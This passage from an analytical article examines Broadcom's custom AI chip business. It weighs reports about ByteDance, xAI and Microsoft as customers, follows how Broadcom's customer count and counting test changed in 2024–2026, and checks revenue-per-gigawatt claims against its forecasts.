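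A 5-nanometre process makes the density limit harder to meet, because it fits more circuits into each square millimetre. But the designer can fill some of the area with memory, which does not count as arithmetic and is useful for inference. A custom chip may also lose less under these limits than a GPU, since the customer can choose the operations it most needs.

Later rules made such a project less predictable. In January 2025 the US government told chip manufacturers to presume that advanced data centre chips were restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for them. Broadcom is an approved designer, so its involvement could help a customer like ByteDance get a chip made, although the performance limits would still apply. Three months later the government required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under those limits. After that, a company could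 no longer assume that a chip that complied when design began would still be exportable when it was finished.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its export policy and began to consider licences case by case for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which it would previously have been expected to refuse. The H200's total processing performance is more than three times the level at which the 2023 rules restrict every data centre chip. If ByteDance can buy chips like that, it has less reason to pay to develop a deliberately limited one. It would still depend on licences, though, and its own chip might be cheaper to run.

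In February 2026 Reuters, again citing unnamed people, reported that ByteDance was discussing production of an AI inference chip with Samsung Electronics. ByteDance said the information about its chip project was inaccurate. Samsung would replace TSMC as the manufacturer, but that doesn't show whether Broadcom or anyone else is helping with the design. Nobody has confirmed that the 5-nanometre chip from 2024 reached tape-out.

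### xAI and Microsoft

The claim about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has weaker support. It comes from a September 2025 headline in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, *Broadcom secures US$10B ASIC win, Apple and xAI next in line*, published just after Tan announced the $10 billion order that turned out to be Anthropic's. "Next in line" describes a possible future customer, so the headline does not report an order from xAI. Neither xAI nor Broadcom has confirmed that they are working on a chip together.

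In December 2025 The Information reported, citing an unnamed source, that Microsoft was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom and might move work there from Marvell, a competing design firm. Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, a new version of its own accelerator, in January 2026. A chip from the Broadcom talks would take years to develop, so the Maia 200 is not evidence of a deal.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that Microsoft has access to the chip designs OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. If Microsoft built accelerators from those designs, Broadcom might supply them, but neither company has announced such an order.

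## How Broadcom counted its customers for investors

Broadcom's customer count limits how many of the reports about Apple, ByteDance and the others can be right. Tan has raised the count three times since September 2025, twice without naming the new customer.

| Date | Customers | Prospects | What Broadcom disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3 | – | A third customer's chip, shown at an investor meeting |
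| March 2025 | 3 | 4 | Two of the four prospects were new |
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | One prospect had ordered more than $10 billion of racks |
| December 2025 | 5 | Not given | A new customer had ordered $1 billion of products for late 2026 |
| March 2026 | 6 | Not given | The sixth customer was OpenAI |
| June 2026 | 6 | Not given | Two unnamed customers had ordered $6 billion between them |
| September 2026 | 6 | Not given | Four of the six would be "huge" |

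The 2024 entry comes from Futurum Group's *Broadcom “Enabling AI Infrastructure” Investor Meeting 2024*, in which an analyst recalls that Broadcom "brought out a third design". Tan gave the later figures on earnings calls. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Broadcom "now has six customers", which may make the change look more recent than it was, since Tan had first given that number three months earlier.

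In March 2025 Tan also said he expected Broadcom's three customers at the time to create a market of $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. This estimate covered what the three might spend on accelerators and AI networking, including with Broadcom's competitors, so it was not a forecast of Broadcom's sales. It excluded the four prospects. Tan thought each of them could eventually want as much as the first three, but said "they will probably get there later". But Anthropic, which Tan later said had been one of the prospects, is now on course to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

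### When a prospect becomes a customer

Chip design firms often announce a "design win" when a customer chooses them. Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank pointed out on the March 2025 call that many of these chips never reach the promised volume, or never ship at all. Tan replied that Broadcom doesn't count a company as a customer until it has deployed the chip at scale, and that deploying 5,000 would be "a joke". He said it takes about a year to get from tape-out to a finished product, then another six months to a year to reach volume production, so it could take up to two years after tape-out for a prospect to count as a customer.

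Six months later Tan used an easier test. In AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he says that a prospect had "released production orders" and that Broadcom therefore considered it a "qualified customer", although Broadcom did not expect to deliver the racks it had ordered until the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The company added to the count in December had also placed an order for delivery about a year later. Neither company would have counted yet under the March 2025 test.

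Tan didn't say he had changed the test. He may have meant "qualified" to mark the difference, but elsewhere on the September call he referred to four customers without using that word.

An order is still a sensible test, because it commits the buyer to more than a design contract does and investors hear about it sooner than a deployment. But the change makes the growth from three customers to six look faster than it was. Under the old test, the count would have stayed at three in September 2025 and probably reached four a year later, when Anthropic was receiving Ironwood in high volume but OpenAI had only just begun to receive its chips.

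OpenAI announced its 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom in October 2025, but Tan did not count OpenAI as a customer until the following March. On the December call, Christopher Rolland of Susquehanna asked whether the agreement was non-binding. Tan distinguished the agreement from the work on OpenAI's chip, which he said was very advanced and "will have a committed element", according to AlphaStreet. The most likely explanation for the delay is that OpenAI made a firm commitment between that call and the one in March. Tan has not confirmed this, although by June he could cite a contract for 1.3 gigawatts.

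Tan has also become more open to working with startups. "We don't do it for start-ups," he said in March 2025, explaining that Broadcom wanted customers who would last through several generations of chips. By September 2026, he expected Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which he called startups, to become Broadcom's two largest XPU customers.

### Who the six are

Tan has named Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Identifying the other two takes some inference, starting with the three customers Broadcom had in 2024.

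Analysts took those three to be Google, Meta and ByteDance. In 2024, Futurum Group described Google and Meta as rumoured customers, and Broadcom has since confirmed both. Futurum's analyst said of the third, "Who knows?" He described all three as consumer companies, which fits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but also many other companies.

In March 2025, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether new US export rules threatened Broadcom's work for any of the three customers, and Tan said he had no concerns. Rasgon then asked whether that meant none of the chips were going to China or to Chinese customers. "No comment," Tan said. "Are you trying to locate who they are?" Tan's lack of concern doesn't rule out ByteDance, since Broadcom could have designed a chip that complied with the rules. The identification still depends on the 2024 press reports and analysts' guesses.

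The customer with the $1 billion order is harder to identify. In December 2025, two analysts suggested it was OpenAI, but Tan refused to answer. Three months later he introduced OpenAI as a new, sixth customer, which implies that the December customer was someone else. His December remarks also suggest it wasn't OpenAI, because the new customer had already placed its order, while OpenAI's commitment was still to come.

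In December Tan called Anthropic the fourth customer, but in March he listed it second and spoke separately of "customers four and five". Those two can't be the fourth and fifth companies to join, because Anthropic was the fourth. The table below compares the two orders, with the unnamed companies placed by elimination.

| Position | Order of joining | Tan's order in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Google |
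| 2 | Meta | Anthropic |
| 3 | Unnamed, perhaps ByteDance | Meta |
| 4 | Anthropic | Unnamed |
| 5 | Unnamed, with the $1 billion order | Unnamed |
| 6 | OpenAI | OpenAI |

A statement Tan made in June 2026 fits this reconstruction badly. According to MarketBeat, he said he expected shipments to the two unnamed customers to begin in late 2026, but all three original customers, including the one still unnamed, were already receiving XPUs in volume in March 2025. The simplest explanation is that Tan was talking about a new generation of chips for that customer. It is also possible that the customer stopped buying and Broadcom counted another company in its place without announcing the change.

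Tan's remarks on the December 2025 call somewhat support the first explanation. After saying that Anthropic had bought TPUs, he added that "our other two customers" were still developing their own accelerators. He seems to have meant the original customers apart from Google. If so, the unnamed customer was still working with Broadcom then.

Tan's remarks contain a few clues to who placed the $1 billion order. In March 2025 he expected two of the four prospects to tape out their chips that year. By his estimate of the time from tape-out to finished product, those chips would be ready during 2026, which fits the delivery date. In September 2025 Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley recalled that Tan had once described two of the prospects as more like large cloud and internet companies and the other two as more like model developers. Tan replied that they all developed LLMs and that it was hard to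 tell them apart. A year later he said that every customer except Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for its own chips.

These clues suggest a large, established company. Apple fits them better than Microsoft, which was reportedly still discussing future chips with Broadcom the month Tan disclosed the order. But reports about Apple's server chip mention Broadcom only for networking technology, so Apple might not be an XPU customer. No direct evidence connects Apple to the order.

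The count limits how many other companies Broadcom could be working with. In September 2025 Tan said he had identified seven companies, four customers and three prospects, and might add one more prospect. Six are now customers, so one or two prospects remain if nobody has dropped out. If ByteDance is the unnamed original customer, that leaves two or three places for Apple, xAI and Microsoft, and Broadcom could be working with all three only if it had added the extra prospect. Tan has not updated the total of seven. When an analyst mentioned it in June 2026, he answered only the rest of the question.

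### Six customers of very different sizes

Broadcom counts any company that orders accelerators from it as a customer, regardless of who designed the chips. Anthropic therefore counts, even though it ordered Google's TPU. Apple, Cohere and SSI also use TPUs, but Tan did not include them, presumably because they rent the chips through Google's cloud. The six customers have at most five chip programmes between them.

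Tan contrasted buying TPUs with developing an accelerator, and by that contrast, investors who treat all six customers as chip developers will overestimate how committed those customers are. Early coverage encouraged this mistake. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the $10 billion order as one for "custom AI chips" from a fourth customer, which was a fair reading of what Tan had said. Even after naming Anthropic, Tan spoke in December of "each of these five customers" creating separate accelerators for training and inference.

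The count also doesn't reflect how much each customer buys. By December 2025 Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of equipment and the newest customer $1 billion, but each counted as one customer. On Broadcom's September 2026 call, Tan said of the six customers that "4 of them are just simply going to be huge", evidently meaning the four he had named. The other two had together ordered $6 billion by June. If Broadcom delivered all of that in fiscal 2027, it would make up about 5% of the AI revenue forecast for the year.

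The business is concentrated even among the big four. In September Rasgon added up the customers' plans and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and roughly 20 for 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI made up about 6 of the first total and about 15 of the second. Tan accepted the totals. Together the two companies account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts, or 70%, and Anthropic alone accounts for half. They are also the two customers that need help with financing. Meta plans 3 gigawatts through 2028, which leaves about 6 for Google and the two unnamed customers.

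Tan presents the small number of customers as a choice. He said in March 2025 that Broadcom was making "a lot of investment for very few customers" in the hope that each would buy a lot. In September 2026, after describing how hard it is to line up chips, memory, buildings and power, he said he was glad to have only six customers to deal with.

He also argued in June that a few customers can represent a very broad market. Most businesses pay for models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rather than buying accelerators, and the models' developers buy the computing. Because Broadcom supplies chips for all three, it has some protection if users switch between them, but much less if AI spending falls generally or a large customer chooses a different supplier.

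### Revenue per gigawatt

Broadcom expects its AI semiconductor revenue to rise from about $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. Tan had previously said only that 2027 revenue would exceed $100 billion. In September he said that Broadcom had secured enough supply for both years and that demand for 2027 was higher than the forecast. Thuener said the company did not intend to update these figures every quarter.

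Rasgon divided the $115 billion by 10 gigawatts and the $230 billion by 20. Both come to $11.5 billion per gigawatt, which was surprisingly low compared with the figure of about $20 billion discussed on the March 2026 call.

Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen had noticed the problem in June. He recalled Tan giving a range of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, so 10 gigawatts would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in 2027. Tan was then forecasting more than $100 billion. Tan replied that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chips, which makes the gap larger. Earlier on the same call, he had said that revenue per gigawatt was "relatively stable" because newer chips cost more but also use more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. If a chip's price and power both double, a gigawatt holds half as many chips and their total cost stays the same.

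Tan told Rasgon in September that not all 30 gigawatts would ship in fiscal 2027 and 2028, but he did not say how many would. The table shows how the ratio changes if Broadcom still earns $345 billion over the two years.

| Gigawatts shipped over the two years | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 30 | $11.5 billion |
| 20 | $17.3 billion |
| 17.3 | $20 billion |
| 11.5 | $30 billion |

Shipping 20 gigawatts would bring the ratio most of the way back to the March figure and mean that a third of the planned capacity had slipped past fiscal 2028.

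Tan's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt is hard to reconcile with the deployments he expects from individual customers. Even at $20 billion per gigawatt, the 6.3 gigawatts he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to deploy in 2027 would bring in $126 billion, more than Broadcom's forecast for all its AI customers that year. In 2028, the two companies' 15 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion, compared with a forecast of $230 billion for all AI customers. Either Broadcom expects these two customers to run late as well, or it will earn less per gigawatt than Tan said.

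Networking sales make the ratio even less reliable, because companies without a Broadcom XPU also buy its switches. Some of the $345 billion should therefore come from outside the 30 gigawatts, although Tan described all of it as sales to the six customers. If XPUs stayed at 73% of AI revenue, they would bring in about $252 billion over the two years. That is $8.4 billion per gigawatt if all 30 gigawatts ship, or $12.6 billion if 20 do. Including the six customers' networking purchases would raise these figures, but Broadcom doesn't say by how much.

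This weakens Tan's claim that XPUs cost less than half the roughly $40 billion per gigawatt of a competitor's chips, presumably Nvidia's. Rasgon's ratio was low partly because he divided by gigawatts that Tan did not expect to ship. If he had divided by 20 gigawatts, Broadcom's figure would still be under half of the competitor's, but at Tan's own range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, it would be between half and three-quarters. The competitor's figure may also include equipment that Broadcom's customers buy elsewhere, so even a correct ratio would not show how much a customer saves by choosing an XPU.
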